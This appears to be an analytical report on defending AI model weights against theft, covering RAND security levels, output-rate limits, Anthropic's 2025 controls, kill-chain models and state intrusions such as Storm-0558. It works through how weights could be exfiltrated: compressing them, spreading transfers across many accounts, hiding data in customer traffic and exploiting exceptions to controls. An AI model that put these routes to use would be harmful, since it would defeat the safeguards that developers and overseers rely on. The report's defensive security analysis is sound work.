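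Heat-ray, the researchers' program, looks for connections whose removal would cut many computers off from many others. Unlike a minimum-cut calculation, it has no single target to protect. For each proposal, the researchers judged whether employees could still do their work without the connection, using rules based on discussions with the organisation's administrators. The first round produced 78 acceptable changes, which reduced the number of dangerous starting computers from 981 to 453. After ten rounds, 41 remained. The researchers had accepted 1,745 of 9,000 proposals, and the whole exercise took less than three hours.

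They also tried simpler rules that rank groups or accounts separately, by multiplying the numbers of connections leading in and out.

| Changes to the graph | Starting computers, out of 1,000, that lead to more than 1,000 others |
|---|---|
| None | 981 |
| Limit the top-ranked accounts to one computer each | About 780 |
| Remove administrator's rights from the top-ranked groups | About 500 |
| Both of these | About 240 |
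| Ten rounds of Heat-ray | 41 |

The separate rankings did worse because they didn't account for where connections led after the next step. The researchers chose the rules they compared their program against, so the gap may somewhat overstate its advantage. Still, this is fairly direct evidence from a real network that rating each item separately can miss the best places for barriers.

The fall from 981 to 41 was calculated from the graph, and the researchers did not measure the network again after the organisation made the changes. The graph also leaves out software flaws inside the network, bribes and physical access. Data from a single organisation in 2007 are a weak basis for numerical claims about AI developers today.

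Even taken at face value, the remaining 4.1 percent matters against a persistent attacker. An intruder who got onto 20 computers picked at random would have a 57 percent chance of landing on at least one that led to more than 1,000 others. He also wouldn't pick at random. Dunagan and colleagues point out that important administrators have to log in somewhere, so a well-informed intruder would start with the computers they use.

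### Bringing the routes together at the weights

Heat-ray has to protect every computer, because losing thousands of ordinary desktops would be unacceptable to a company. A developer that wants to protect its weights can concentrate on that one asset and build a choke point next to it. RAND's security levels introduce this approach in stages.

| Level | Storage and copies | Access and outgoing data |
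|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; the developer prevents copies that break the rules or searches for them regularly | Only relevant employees, with physical security keys and a record of each use |
| SL3 | A few centrally managed locations; several people, including a key executive, approve each new full copy | Interfaces that make copying difficult, some with output limits |
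| SL4 | Storage physically separate from everything else | Hardware limits on all continuous outgoing connections |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network, except for copies in production use | Very strict limits on any outside connection |

Storing model weights centrally and keeping fewer copies reduces the number of places where an attacker can reach them. Requiring more than one person to approve each new copy means that one stolen account or one bribed employee isn't enough to make one.

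Narrow interfaces let people use the weights without reading them. At SL3, even authorised employees can't open the weights file directly. Customers send text and get text back. Researchers can use functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse, run their own code on a machine with limited output, or work on an isolated network. A function that returns a single weight wouldn't qualify as hard to abuse, because somebody could call it repeatedly until they had all the weights. RAND notes that much of the popular software for debugging models and studying how they work doesn't qualify either, because it gives full access to the weights. Adopting these interfaces changes how researchers work, and they will have good reasons to ask for exceptions.

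### The time calculation

How much a limit on outgoing data helps depends partly on how long it makes the theft take:

transfer time = amount of data ÷ transfer rate

At one megabyte per second, one terabyte of weights takes 11.6 days to transfer. If the thief first compresses the weights sixteenfold, the transfer takes about 17 hours. A security team would probably notice an eleven-day transfer but could easily miss one that starts on Saturday morning and ends that night.

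The factor of sixteen comes from Brown and colleagues, who found that a thief can compress weights much further than a company serving customers would, because the thief can accept a copy that needs more training before it works well. In their main test, compressing a model with 1.5 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 1.15 lowered its score on a general knowledge test from 56.5 to 54.9 percent. This is compression by a factor of about fourteen rather than sixteen, which would make the transfer take about 20 hours.

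It is less clear that the sixteenfold compression factor applies to a leading model. A 7-billion-weight model's score fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent when compressed about tenfold, although the researchers gave it only a twentieth as much training afterwards. They also suggest that a 70-billion-weight model might tolerate 160-fold compression, based on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, but they did not fully test the model's performance. A cautious defender can reasonably assume sixteenfold compression, though it has not been established for the largest models.

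The next table applies it to several limits that RAND gives as examples, for a one-terabyte model.

| Limit on outgoing data | Full copy | Sixteenfold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte per second (for comparison) | 11.6 days | 17 hours |
| 50 researchers with 1 GB a month each | 20 months | 38 days |
| 5 percent of the weights' size per year (SL4) | 20 years | 15 months |
| 1 percent of the weights' size per year (SL3) | 100 years | 6 years |
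| 400 KB per hour (SL3) | 285 years | 18 years |

The 1 percent limit and the researchers' quotas are both examples for SL3, but for a model of this size the quotas allow far more than the limit. Fifty researchers with a gigabyte a month each could take out 600 GB a year, which is 60 percent of the weights. One researcher would need more than five years to remove even the compressed copy, so the quotas are a good defence against a single insider but a poor one against an intruder who controls all 50 accounts. The Heat-ray figures suggest that an intruder with one account can sometimes get many more, so the developer also needs a limit on the total taken out across all accounts.

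Fifteen months under the SL4 limit is also uncomfortably short, because many well-resourced intrusions go unnoticed for years. RAND partly allows for this. It says the right threshold needs more research and advises developers to assume the effective size of the weights is at most a tenth of the file size. If the 5 percent limit were applied to a tenth of the file, the compressed copy would take 12.5 years.

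### Anthropic's controls in 2025

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company began to build a choke point around its model weights. Anthropic introduced the measures in May 2025 with its Claude Opus 4 model. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically.

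Anthropic also limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It called these controls preliminary and published neither the rate nor any test results, so outsiders can't calculate how long it would take to copy the weights out. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, a shorter announcement, describes the goal as limits so low that even an intruder who has otherwise significantly compromised the company would find it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone notices. Anthropic said the work had already helped its security team understand where data was leaving its systems and might eventually lead to isolated networks for the weights.

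Anthropic did not claim that these measures would stop a state. The standard they implement covers criminal groups, corporate spies, basic insiders and state programmes that use untargeted methods. It excludes states that specifically target the company, "e.g., through novel attack chains or insider compromise". It therefore mostly leaves out intrusions that combine methods in new ways, which are the ones where separate ratings are most likely to mislead. Anthropic also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as remaining work, and each exception is a possible route around the choke point.

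### Copies that the choke point doesn't cover

A limit protects only the copies behind it. If a developer keeps one copy behind the 5 percent limit and a researcher has left another on a server that can send a megabyte per second, a thief can take the second copy in 17 hours instead of 15 months. RAND's description of SL2 allows several untracked copies on a network, as long as the developer prevents or regularly searches for copies that break its rules. Ordinary employees lose the ability to make more copies only at SL3.

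Other companies hold some copies of the weights, so developers have more people and systems to trust. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have equivalent controls, including multi-person approval, access logs and protection against insiders. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't meet the SL4 requirements for isolated storage, though a more specialised service might.

### People who run the controls

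Someone has to be able to change the limit, approve the approvers and repair the system when it breaks. An intruder who gains that person's access may be able to change these controls himself. A two-person rule has a similar weakness if one administrator can reset both people's accounts. Heat-ray's measurements suggest that in a network like the one it studied, the second approver's computer might be only a few logins away from the first. Requiring a physical key should help, because an intruder in another country can't pick it up.

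RAND's SL3 requires at least two people to approve changes to sensitive code, and no other tool may bypass that approval. At SL4, a change to the code that handles access to the weights has to wait at least 24 hours, so that an intruder who has taken over several employees' devices can't propose and approve it overnight. SL4 also requires a physical limit on output, such as a cable that can't carry more data than the limit allows. Even an administrator can't raise that limit remotely, so a remote intruder would also need somebody in the building, which would make the intrusion a blended one.

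Special hardware could also keep administrators from reading the weights. *Confidential computing* encrypts data in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected part of the chip. RAND includes it at SL4 but judged in 2024 that it was not yet ready for production use on AI chips and that existing versions did not resist physical attacks. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts in AI, security and government what the field should work on. Confidential computing came fourth in importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth, so the experts evidently thought both still needed a lot of work. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI developers and helped design the ranking method. Irregular's disclosed interest is mainly in other recommendations, such as testing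 and audits.

### Serving millions of customers

The strictest limits are hard to combine with selling access to a model. Brown and colleagues assume 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text, or about 30 KB. That comes to 3 terabytes a day, three times the size of the model in the example. The SL4 limit of 5 percent a year would allow about 137 MB a day, enough for roughly 4,600 such users. Compression would help, but it would not shrink the text by the required factor of about 20,000.

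A developer could run many separate installations, each with its own copy of the weights and its own limit, but an intruder who got into several could take a different part of the weights from each. The total limit would then rise with the number of installations he controlled. This arithmetic probably explains some of the heated disagreement among RAND's experts. A strict limit is very effective for a research copy that few people use, but nearly impossible for a popular product. RAND's SL5 benchmark likewise exempts copies in production use from complete isolation and calls for new hardware to protect them.

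A thief can also hide stolen data in customer traffic. In the case Brown and colleagues consider most favourable to the thief, he controls 200,000 customer accounts and can use a tenth of the output they receive. With text alone, the sixteenfold-compressed terabyte would take about 104 days to exfiltrate. If each account also received one image a day, it would take two days. These figures depend heavily on the assumptions, including that nobody detects the false accounts, but they show how much the type of output affects the speed of the theft.

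The paper's main advice on limits is therefore that the developer should restrict outgoing data to the minimum that real customers need, and physically separate the servers that hold the language model from those that assemble images, sound and video. The connection between them then only has to carry the language model's output, and the bulky files leave from machines that don't hold its weights.

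### Slow theft and other ways out

The extra time that a limit gives the developer to detect a theft is of little use without monitoring. Under the 5 percent limit, the compressed copy takes 456 days to leave. If the developer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of noticing on any given day, as Brown and colleagues assume, the thief finishes undetected 63 percent of the time. If the daily chance is one in a hundred, the thief succeeds only about 1 percent of the time. These servers are easier to monitor than an ordinary office network because they do only one job, but normal use of a model varies a lot, and that variation can mask a slow transfer.

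Stopping a theft partway may not be enough either. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole, but RAND warns that a stolen quarter of the weights might be dangerous if the model uses only some of its parts at a time. If RAND is right, detecting a fifteen-month theft in its last month could be too late.

Brown and colleagues also tested defences that alter the weights. Making the weights harder to compress gained only 3 to 10 percent, which is small compared with the gain from a tighter output limit. They prefer a hidden watermark that records when and where a particular copy was in use. It survived ordinary further training, but they did not test it against someone trying to remove it. The watermark could show the developer which copy leaked, but it can't prevent a theft.

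Network limits do not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a storage device. The terabyte of weights compresses to 62.5 GB, which fits on a memory card. RAND's SL4 bans digital devices near the weights, and its SL5 requires supervision of everyone with physical access. As a developer tightens its network limits, protecting the weights depends more on guards and searches at the door.

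## The Cyber Kill Chain and the Unified Kill Chain

Limits on outgoing data act at the end of a theft, after the intruder has reached the weights. A kill chain describes the whole intrusion as an ordered series of stages, so a defender can see where each protection acts and what the intruder must have done to get that far.

The term "kill chain" comes from American military doctrine, which divides an attack on a target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. It is a "chain" because a failure at any step interrupts the process. In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011), Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin applied the idea to cyberattacks on their employer, the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. They thought that the usual response to intrusions started too late, after the break-in, and that it wrongly assumed a fixable flaw had caused the break-in.

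### Seven stages and six kinds of defence

Their model, which Lockheed Martin later named the Cyber Kill Chain, has seven stages.

| Stage | What the intruder does | Some defences |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Researches the organisation and picks targets, for example from conference websites | Analysis of website visits |
| Weaponization | Packs an exploit and a remote access program into a file, such as a PDF | Network intrusion detection |
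| Delivery | Gets the file to the target, most often by email, website or USB stick | Alert employees, filters |
| Exploitation | Triggers the code through a software flaw or by tricking the user | Patches |
| Installation | Installs a backdoor so that he can come back | Antivirus software |
| Command and control | Has the backdoor contact his server, so that he can work on the machine by hand | Firewall rules |
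| Actions on objectives | Steals or damages data, or moves on to other systems | Audit logs, decoy systems |

Hutchins and colleagues arranged the defences in a matrix, with the stages as rows and six actions from military doctrine as columns: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. At the exploitation stage, monitoring software can detect an exploit, a patch can deny it, and a memory protection feature can disrupt it once it has started. At the last stage, the matrix lists traffic management as a way to degrade a theft, and an AI developer's limits on outgoing data would belong in the same cell. The "destroy" column is empty, presumably because a company can't do much to an intruder's equipment.

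An empty cell shows the security team where it lacks that kind of protection. A team with twenty measures might find that nineteen act before the intruder gets in, which it wouldn't notice from a list.

### Whether one broken link is enough

Hutchins and colleagues argue that an intruder has to complete every stage, so "just one mitigation breaks the chain and thwarts the adversary". They conclude that, contrary to conventional wisdom, persistent attackers have no inherent advantage over defenders.

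This is true of a particular route. If an intruder needs an employee to open an attachment and the mail filter removes it, that attempt fails. But the filter has blocked only one method of delivery, and the intruder can try a website or a USB stick next. To stop every intrusion at the delivery stage, the developer would have to block every method of delivery, and even that would not stop an intrusion that needs no delivery. In an attack graph, a mitigation that closes one route is a cut only if every route passes through it.

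Hutchins and colleagues argue that an attacker's repeated attempts help the defender. Intruders save money by reusing tools and servers, so the defender can look for *indicators* from earlier attempts, such as a sender's address or a particular file. An intruder who wants to avoid detection has to change everything the defender has learned to recognise.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. If the defender has an independent 20 percent chance of stopping an intrusion at each of the seven stages, one attempt succeeds with probability 0.8⁷, or about 21 percent, and the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is about 90 percent. If the defender learns enough from the first failed attempt to raise the chance at each stage from 20 to 40 percent, each later attempt has only about a 3 percent chance of success, and the chance that at least one of the ten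 succeeds falls to 39 percent.

More than half of that remaining risk comes from the first attempt, when the defender has learned nothing yet. This is a problem for a developer guarding weights, since one successful theft is enough to lose control of them. A state agency may also save its best tools for an important target, in which case the target has no earlier attempts to learn from.

### Three emails in March 2009

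The evidence in the paper is a case study of three attempted intrusions against Lockheed Martin. On 3 March 2009, the company's security team found a suspicious attachment in an email about an aerospace conference, which appeared to come from a real employee of the conference's organiser. The email went to only five employees, all of whom had received similar malicious emails before. The attachment exploited a flaw in Adobe's PDF software that Adobe had announced two weeks earlier but not yet patched. It also displayed a harmless document identical to one on the organiser's website, so the team inferred that the attackers had used the site to research their targets.

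The second email arrived the next day with a new subject (missile defence) and new recipients. It came through a different internet address, but the sender's account, the exploit and the backdoor were the same. The team concluded that both emails belonged to one campaign and blocked the second using what it had learned from the first.

The third email, sent on 23 March, had a new sender, new recipients, the subject "Celebrities Without Makeup" and a PowerPoint file with a zero-day exploit. Microsoft acknowledged the flaw ten days later and released a patch in May. However, the attackers had used the same internet address as for the second email, the same method of disguising the file's contents, though with a different key, and the same backdoor and control server as in both earlier attempts. These similarities were enough for the team to recognise and stop the attack, even though none of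 the defenders had seen the exploit before.

| Part of the attack | 3 March | 4 March | 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients and subject | First set | New | New |
| Sender's account | First | Same | New |
| Sender's internet address | First | New | Same as 4 March |
| Exploit | PDF flaw, no patch yet | Same | PowerPoint zero-day |
| Backdoor and control server | First | Same | Same |

The zero-day exploit was the most advanced part of the third attempt, which failed because the attackers had saved effort on the parts around the exploit. A rating of the exploit alone would have missed this weakness. Hutchins and colleagues criticise vendors who advertise "zero-day protection" because an exploit is only one change in a longer process.

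The case shows that the method can work, but not how often it does. Lockheed Martin's own staff selected the case, and all three attempts failed, so it provides no evidence about intrusions the company missed. If the attackers had also replaced the backdoor, the control server and the internet address, the team could have recognised little except the method of disguise.

### Intrusions that skip stages

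Hutchins and colleagues designed the seven stages around malware that arrives from outside. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password doesn't need an exploit or a backdoor, and a bribed employee with access to the weights can go almost directly to the last stage. If the defender has a 20 percent chance of stopping an intruder at each stage, going through three stages instead of seven raises the intruder's chance of success from 21 to 51 percent.

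The Cyber Kill Chain also puts the part of the route that matters most for weight theft into a single phase. In the invented route to the weight store, every step after the employee's laptop falls under "actions on objectives", in which Hutchins and colleagues include lateral movement. A developer could therefore have strong defences in the other six phases and very little protection between an ordinary laptop and the weights.

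Dark Reading's *Deconstructing The Cyber Kill Chain* makes this complaint more harshly, arguing that the model reinforces an old habit of guarding the perimeter against malicious software, when a determined attacker will always get in and can then move around freely. This is a fair criticism of how many companies use the model, but it is somewhat unfair to the original kill chain paper, whose matrix includes defences for the last stage and which treats early detection as one of several aims.

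### ATT&CK lists techniques without fixing their order

In 2012, MITRE, a non-profit American research organisation, used its own seven-stage kill chain. The last stage was "maintain", in which the intruder secures long-term access. MITRE (2012) distinguished chances to detect the intruder before the exploit from chances to respond after it. The following year, MITRE began work on ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what intruders do, which came out of exercises in detecting them after a break-in.

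*MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) describes the ATT&CK catalogue as based on real-world observations. It groups *techniques*, the methods intruders use, under *tactics*, which are short-term goals such as obtaining credentials or moving to another system. This use of "tactics" is a little confusing because most people would call the methods tactics (*Just what are "tactics"?*). Many techniques have more specific sub-techniques, and the entries record which groups have used them.

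*Mitre ATTACK 101* explains that MITRE's team had found the stages of kill chains too abstract to connect an intruder's behaviour with particular defences. A defender who knows that "installation" comes fifth still doesn't know what to look for on a computer. *Mitre ATTACK 101* also points out that intruders can easily change their internet addresses and files, so looking for these helps only for a while. Lockheed Martin's team caught the third email largely because the attackers had not changed them. A group's habits, such as the way it collects passwords, are probably harder to change.

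ATT&CK lists its tactics in columns that run roughly from reconnaissance to damage, much like the stages of a kill chain. However, F5's *What Is MITRE ATT&CK?* notes that an attack need not use every tactic or follow the order of the columns. Some techniques also appear under more than one tactic. For example, an intruder can use a stolen login to get in and, months later, to stay unnoticed.

MITRE updates the catalogue as analysts report new attacks. In April 2026, according to its *Updates* (2026), it split the tactic of evading defences into two, one for hiding and one for impairing the defences. MITRE reports that the October 2026 release added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems and more techniques involving AI. But a catalogue of observed behaviour can't include techniques that nobody has detected, which is also a weakness of RAND's list of vectors.

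### Pols's eighteen phases

The Unified Kill Chain combines the two approaches. Paul Pols developed it in 2017 in his master's thesis at Leiden University, *Modeling Fancy Bear Cyber Attacks*, and has since revised it. He based the model on intrusions by Fancy Bear, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence, and on exercises by the *red team* at Fox-IT, the Dutch security company where he worked. A red team is a group of hackers whom clients hire to attack them as a real intruder would.

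The later versions arrange 18 phases in three groups, called "In", "Through" and "Out". Packt's *The Unified Kill Chain* uses the longer names "Initial Foothold", "Network Propagation" and "Action on Objectives".

| Group | Phase | What the intruder does |
|---|---|---|
| In | Reconnaissance | Researches and selects targets |
| In | Resource development | Prepares tools, accounts and servers |
| In | Delivery | Gets a malicious object to the target |
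| In | Social engineering | Manipulates people into unsafe actions |
| In | Exploitation | Uses a flaw in a system |
| In | Persistence | Secures lasting access |
| In | Defense evasion | Avoids detection and other defences |
| In | Command and control | Communicates with the systems he controls |
| Through | Pivoting | Sends traffic through one system to reach others |
| Through | Discovery | Learns about the system and its network |
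| Through | Privilege escalation | Gains higher permissions |
| Through | Execution | Runs his own code |
| Through | Credential access | Obtains passwords or other credentials |
| Through | Lateral movement | Gains control of other systems |
| Out | Collection | Finds and gathers the data he wants |
| Out | Exfiltration | Takes the data out |
| Out | Impact | Manipulates or destroys systems or data |
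| Out | Objectives | Achieves the strategic purpose of the attack |

The hypothetical theft now spans several phases instead of falling within the last one. The intruder uses social engineering to get the employee's password, credential access to get the administrator's, lateral movement to enter the weight store, and collection and exfiltration to take the weights. The developer can check its defences at each phase.

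### Why pivoting is a separate phase

Pivoting and lateral movement are easy to confuse because an intruder often does one right after the other. An intruder pivots by sending traffic through a system he controls to reach systems that he couldn't contact from outside. In lateral movement, he then takes control of one of those systems, for example by logging in with stolen credentials.

Suppose the weight store accepts connections only from the company's internal network. An attacker then needs both a machine that can reach the store and credentials that the store will accept. An administrator's password is useless to someone on the internet, and so is control of a laptop that has no connection to the store. The attack graph tool MulVAL similarly separates reaching a computer from taking it over.

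Pivoting and lateral movement also call for different defences. Dividing the network into separate parts makes pivoting harder, and limiting who can log in where makes lateral movement harder. If a kill chain combined them into one phase, a developer might restrict logins and consider the phase covered, even though every laptop could still connect to the system that stores the model weights.

Pivoting also explains why the middle group of phases can repeat. From each new system, the intruder may be able to reach others, look around again, steal more credentials and move on. In a long intrusion, he may repeat these steps many times before finding anything worth taking.

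### Phases skipped, repeated and reordered

Pols found that intruders skip phases, repeat them and carry them out in different orders. A handful of cases is enough to refute the claim that an intruder must pass through every stage, because a single intrusion that skipped one would do. An intruder who bypasses a phase also bypasses its defences, so Pols recommends layered defences at the phases that are essential to an attack or occur most often, rather than focusing mainly on stopping attacks as early as possible.

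Pols's cases are weaker evidence about how often intruders use each phase. They come from one state group and one company's testers, and testers work with the client's permission, within agreed limits and to a deadline. Pols also built the model from these cases, so its good fit to them doesn't show how well it would fit another group's intrusions. State campaigns by other groups provide a better test.

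The Unified Kill Chain's flexibility also makes it harder to test. The original kill chain makes a definite claim about order, which turned out to be false for some intrusions. If an intruder can skip, repeat or rearrange any of the unified model's 18 phases, hardly any intrusion could contradict it, so it is closer to a well-organised vocabulary than a prediction. The dependencies between actions are a more reliable guide to order than the phase numbers, because an intruder can't pivot through a system he doesn't control or steal weights he hasn't reached.

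### Using the order to investigate

Even an imperfect ordering of attack steps helps a defender more than a list of vectors does. RAND lists social engineering and expanding illegitimate access separately. Either kill chain makes it clear that expanding access depends on some earlier access, and a security team can look for signs of the intruder before, between and after the two steps.

Hutchins and colleagues use this dependence to work backwards. A team that finds a backdoor communicating with an outside server can infer that delivery, exploitation and installation have already succeeded, and look for evidence of how. Otherwise, it may remove the backdoor but leave open the route the intruder used to get in. Because an intruder may have skipped a stage, the team should check that each earlier stage actually happened.

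They also recommend studying failed attempts to work out what would have happened next. If a filter stops a malicious email because it recognises the sender, the team should still examine the attachment. It may contain a new exploit that the attackers could later deliver another way, and a team that only counts blocked emails would miss it.

### Adding costs to the stages

Neither kill chain gives the probability that a stage will succeed, the alternatives open to an intruder if it fails, or the costs of those alternatives. *Breaking the cyber kill chain by modelling resource costs* attaches a small tree to each of Lockheed Martin's seven stages to add the alternatives and their costs. The intruder needs every resource listed for a stage, such as skills, equipment or an insider's help, but only one way of getting each. Each alternative has a cost range and a confidence value between 0 and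 1 for the quality of the evidence.

The paper's example is an attack on a ship's electronic chart system, loosely based on a demonstration researchers carried out with the Norwegian navy. The attacker needs a copy of the system to study, which he could run as fairly cheap software or buy as a unit for $10,000 to $30,000. Delivery is expensive because the system has no outside connection, so he has to get onto the bridge or bribe someone. The ship's owner would lose much of this protection by allowing updates over the internet. Unlike a bare list of stages, the example shows which stage makes the attack expensive, though the costs are the paper's own estimates.

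As in an attack tree, adding up the costs can count one purchase twice when the attacker uses the same chart unit for both reconnaissance and delivery. The model also multiplies the confidence values together, so the total confidence falls quickly as an analyst adds detail. Ten resources with a confidence of 0.8 each give a total of about 0.11.

All eight security professionals who tried the tool agreed that it would raise awareness of the threat. One found it "especially interesting" that making a single resource unavailable would stop the entire attack. Others replied, in effect, that a defender can't make many of these resources unavailable. The original claim about broken links has the same problem.

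### Recording branches with Attack Flow

ATT&CK can list six techniques that a group used in a campaign without showing which led to which. *MITRE Open CTI Contribution to Cyber Situational Awareness* (Maidens, 2024) identifies this gap and proposes a way to record the sequence. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which MITRE runs with companies that use ATT&CK, published its own solution, Attack Flow, in 2022.

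An Attack Flow is a machine-readable diagram of actions joined by arrows. An analyst can link each action to an ATT&CK technique and show the accounts or machines it affects. A *condition* has separate branches for true and false, and an *operator* joins branches with AND or OR.

For the invented theft, the analyst might start with a phishing email, followed by the condition that the employee gives away the password. If the condition is true, the intruder logs in to the laptop, and if it is false, he uses a zero-day. Both branches lead to control of the laptop, so an OR operator joins them there, and the flow continues to the administrator's credentials and the weight store. The diagram shows both the order of the steps and the alternative to a failed step, which neither kill chain does.

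Analysts often draw attack flows from reports of real incidents, which mostly describe the branch the intruder took. If a password worked, nobody may ever learn that the intruder also had a zero-day ready. Analysts can add other plausible branches, but then part of the flow is a guess. Attack Flow lets them state how confident they are that an action took place, but calculating the danger of a route requires the probability that the action would succeed. Unlike attack graph software, the format doesn't search a network for routes, so a flow can only contain combinations that somebody has observed or thought of.

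## State intrusions compared with the kill-chain stages

States can spend years on an intrusion and change methods when one fails, so their campaigns are a demanding test of any model with a fixed order of stages. Investigators have described three in some detail. In 2023 Storm-0558, a Chinese group, stole American government email. Later that year the Russian group Midnight Blizzard broke into Microsoft. Volt Typhoon, another Chinese group, spent years inside the networks of American utilities and transport companies.

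### Storm-0558 and the key from 2016

When someone logs in to an online mailbox, the service issues a *token*, a digital pass that saves them from logging in again for every message. Microsoft signs its tokens with secret keys, and its mail service accepts any token with a valid signature. Storm-0558 had obtained one of these keys, so it could make its own tokens and open other people's mailboxes. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and private experts, reconstructs the case in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

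The key dated from 2016 and should have worked only for consumer accounts. Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021, but that year it stopped replacing consumer keys after a major outage linked to the manual procedure for doing so. It had no automatic alert for keys that were too old. Microsoft had also begun to list its consumer and business keys in one place without adequately updating the software that had to tell them apart, so its business mail service accepted tokens signed with a consumer key.

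The signing key alone would have opened consumer mailboxes, and the flaw was of little use without a key. Together they gave access to essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service for organisations. An expert rating the flaw separately could reasonably have scored it very low, because nobody outside Microsoft was supposed to have a signing key.

The group got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and into 503 related personal accounts. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone and had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks.

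Nobody has established how the attackers got Microsoft's key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, including theft by an employee and the use of a quantum computer, and was still investigating them nine months later. In September 2023 it said the key had probably been in a file saved during a system crash, but it later admitted that it had found no such file containing the key.

The best lead on the cause of the later intrusion is an earlier one. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 compromised an engineer's device at Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft bought in 2020. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer credentials for its corporate network. In 2021 the group captured a token and used it to log in as the engineer, then looked for documents about how Microsoft manages identities. Microsoft thinks this intrusion probably led to the later one, mainly because it knows of no other intrusion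 by the same group, but it has no direct evidence of the link.

If Microsoft is right, the intrusion began on a device that Microsoft didn't yet own and took at least three years to reach the State Department's mail. The intruders did some of their reconnaissance after the first break-in, from inside Microsoft, where they could read its internal documents. The State Department's computers never received a malicious file, and almost every step before the email theft happened on systems the department couldn't inspect.

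### Midnight Blizzard's second use of stolen email

Microsoft (2024) detected Midnight Blizzard on 12 January 2024 and traced the break-in to late November 2023. The group had used a *password spray*, trying a few likely passwords on many accounts, to get into an account in an old test *tenant*, a separate area of Microsoft's cloud service. According to iTnews' *Russian threat group crafted malicious OAuth apps to breach Microsoft*, the tenant lacked multifactor authentication, and the intruders then took over an old test application that still had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems. From there they reached the email of senior leaders and of security and legal staff.

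Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) says that company policy would require multifactor authentication if the same team set up the tenant today. This is probably true, but the tenant was older than the policy. An analyst who built an attack graph from Microsoft's current rules, instead of from the accounts that existed, would have left out the route the intruders took.

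The campaign continued after it was detected. In March 2024 Microsoft disclosed that the group was using information from the stolen emails to gain, or try to gain, access to more of the company's systems. ITPro's *Microsoft says Midnight Blizzard hacker group accessed source code and internal systems* reports that the group reached source code repositories. The data taken in the last stage of the first intrusion had therefore served as reconnaissance for the next. For an AI developer, the theft of email alone can put the model weights at risk, because the emails may contain passwords or show who can open the weight store.

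Hewlett Packard Enterprise announced in the same month as Microsoft that the group had also breached its cloud email. A kill chain for either company would show only that company's intrusion, although the group was working on at least two at once.

### Volt Typhoon and access without a theft

In February 2024 the American cybersecurity agency CISA, the NSA, the FBI and partner agencies described Volt Typhoon in *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*. The group had been in some victims' networks for at least five years. The agencies inferred that it was preparing to disrupt services in a future crisis, because its choice of targets and its behaviour didn't fit ordinary espionage. The public evidence for this purpose is much weaker than the evidence for the access.

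Volt Typhoon typically gets in through a flaw in an internet-facing device, such as a router or a firewall. It then obtains administrators' credentials and works with valid accounts and the tools already on the victim's computers, so antivirus software has little to find. The agencies found that it had repeatedly copied password databases from the same organisations, in one case over about four years, presumably because old passwords stop working. Its traffic passes through hijacked routers in homes and small offices unconnected with the victim.

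State intruders may not reach the kill chain's final stage for years, and until then a security team that looks mainly for theft or damage would see neither. An equally patient group could enter an AI developer's network well before the developer has trained the model the group wants.

### The three campaigns, stage by stage

The table sets the campaigns against Lockheed Martin's seven stages.

| Stage | Storm-0558 | Midnight Blizzard | Volt Typhoon |
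|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Partly inside Microsoft, two years earlier | Before entry, and again in the stolen email | Before entry and throughout |
| Weaponization | Forged tokens | None needed to get in | An exploit for a router or similar device |
| Delivery | Nothing sent to the mail customers | A guessed password | Direct attack on the device |
| Exploitation | Flaw in Microsoft's token checks | No multifactor authentication; an application with too much access | Device flaw, then valid accounts |
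| Installation | None at the mail customers | Malicious cloud applications | Little or no malware |
| Command and control | Rented servers logging in to the mail service | The cloud service itself | Hijacked routers |
| Actions on objectives | Took email | Took email and used it for further attacks | Kept access for later |

An analyst can fill nearly every cell, but only by defining the stages loosely. A guessed password can be called a "delivery", for example, but a mail filter meant to protect that stage would not block it. In two of the three cases, even excellent defences against malicious attachments would not have stopped any part of the intrusion.

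The table also doesn't show that several organisations were involved. Affirmed Networks might have noticed the compromised device, Microsoft might have noticed someone reading its identity documents, and the State Department could notice only unusual access to its mail. Under the kill-chain model, each defender should try to stop the intruder as early as possible, but this is little help to a defender that can see only the end of the intrusion. An AI developer that depends on an outside company's login service is in much the same position as the State Department.

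All three campaigns are well known partly because they were unusual, so we can't use them to estimate what share of state intrusions skip or repeat stages.

### How long intruders stay

*Dwell time* is the time between an intruder's entry and discovery. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reported in *M-Trends 2025* that the median dwell time for the intrusions it investigated in 2024 was 11 days. In *Another BRICKSTORM* (2025), Google and Mandiant described a campaign in which suspected Chinese spies used a backdoor called BRICKSTORM and stayed undetected for an average of 393 days. Their victims included law firms, technology companies and providers of online software.

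The gap is partly statistical. A few very long stays can pull up an average without affecting a median, and the 11-day median includes extortion cases in which the criminals announce themselves. But the BRICKSTORM intruders also hid their backdoor on network appliances and similar equipment that can't run ordinary detection software.

In many of these cases, Mandiant couldn't tell how the intruders had got in because they had stayed so long that the records from the time of entry had expired before the investigation began. A company that keeps its records for 90 days would have lost the first 303 days of an average case. Its security team could then no longer follow the advice of Hutchins and colleagues to work backwards from the backdoor to the break-in.

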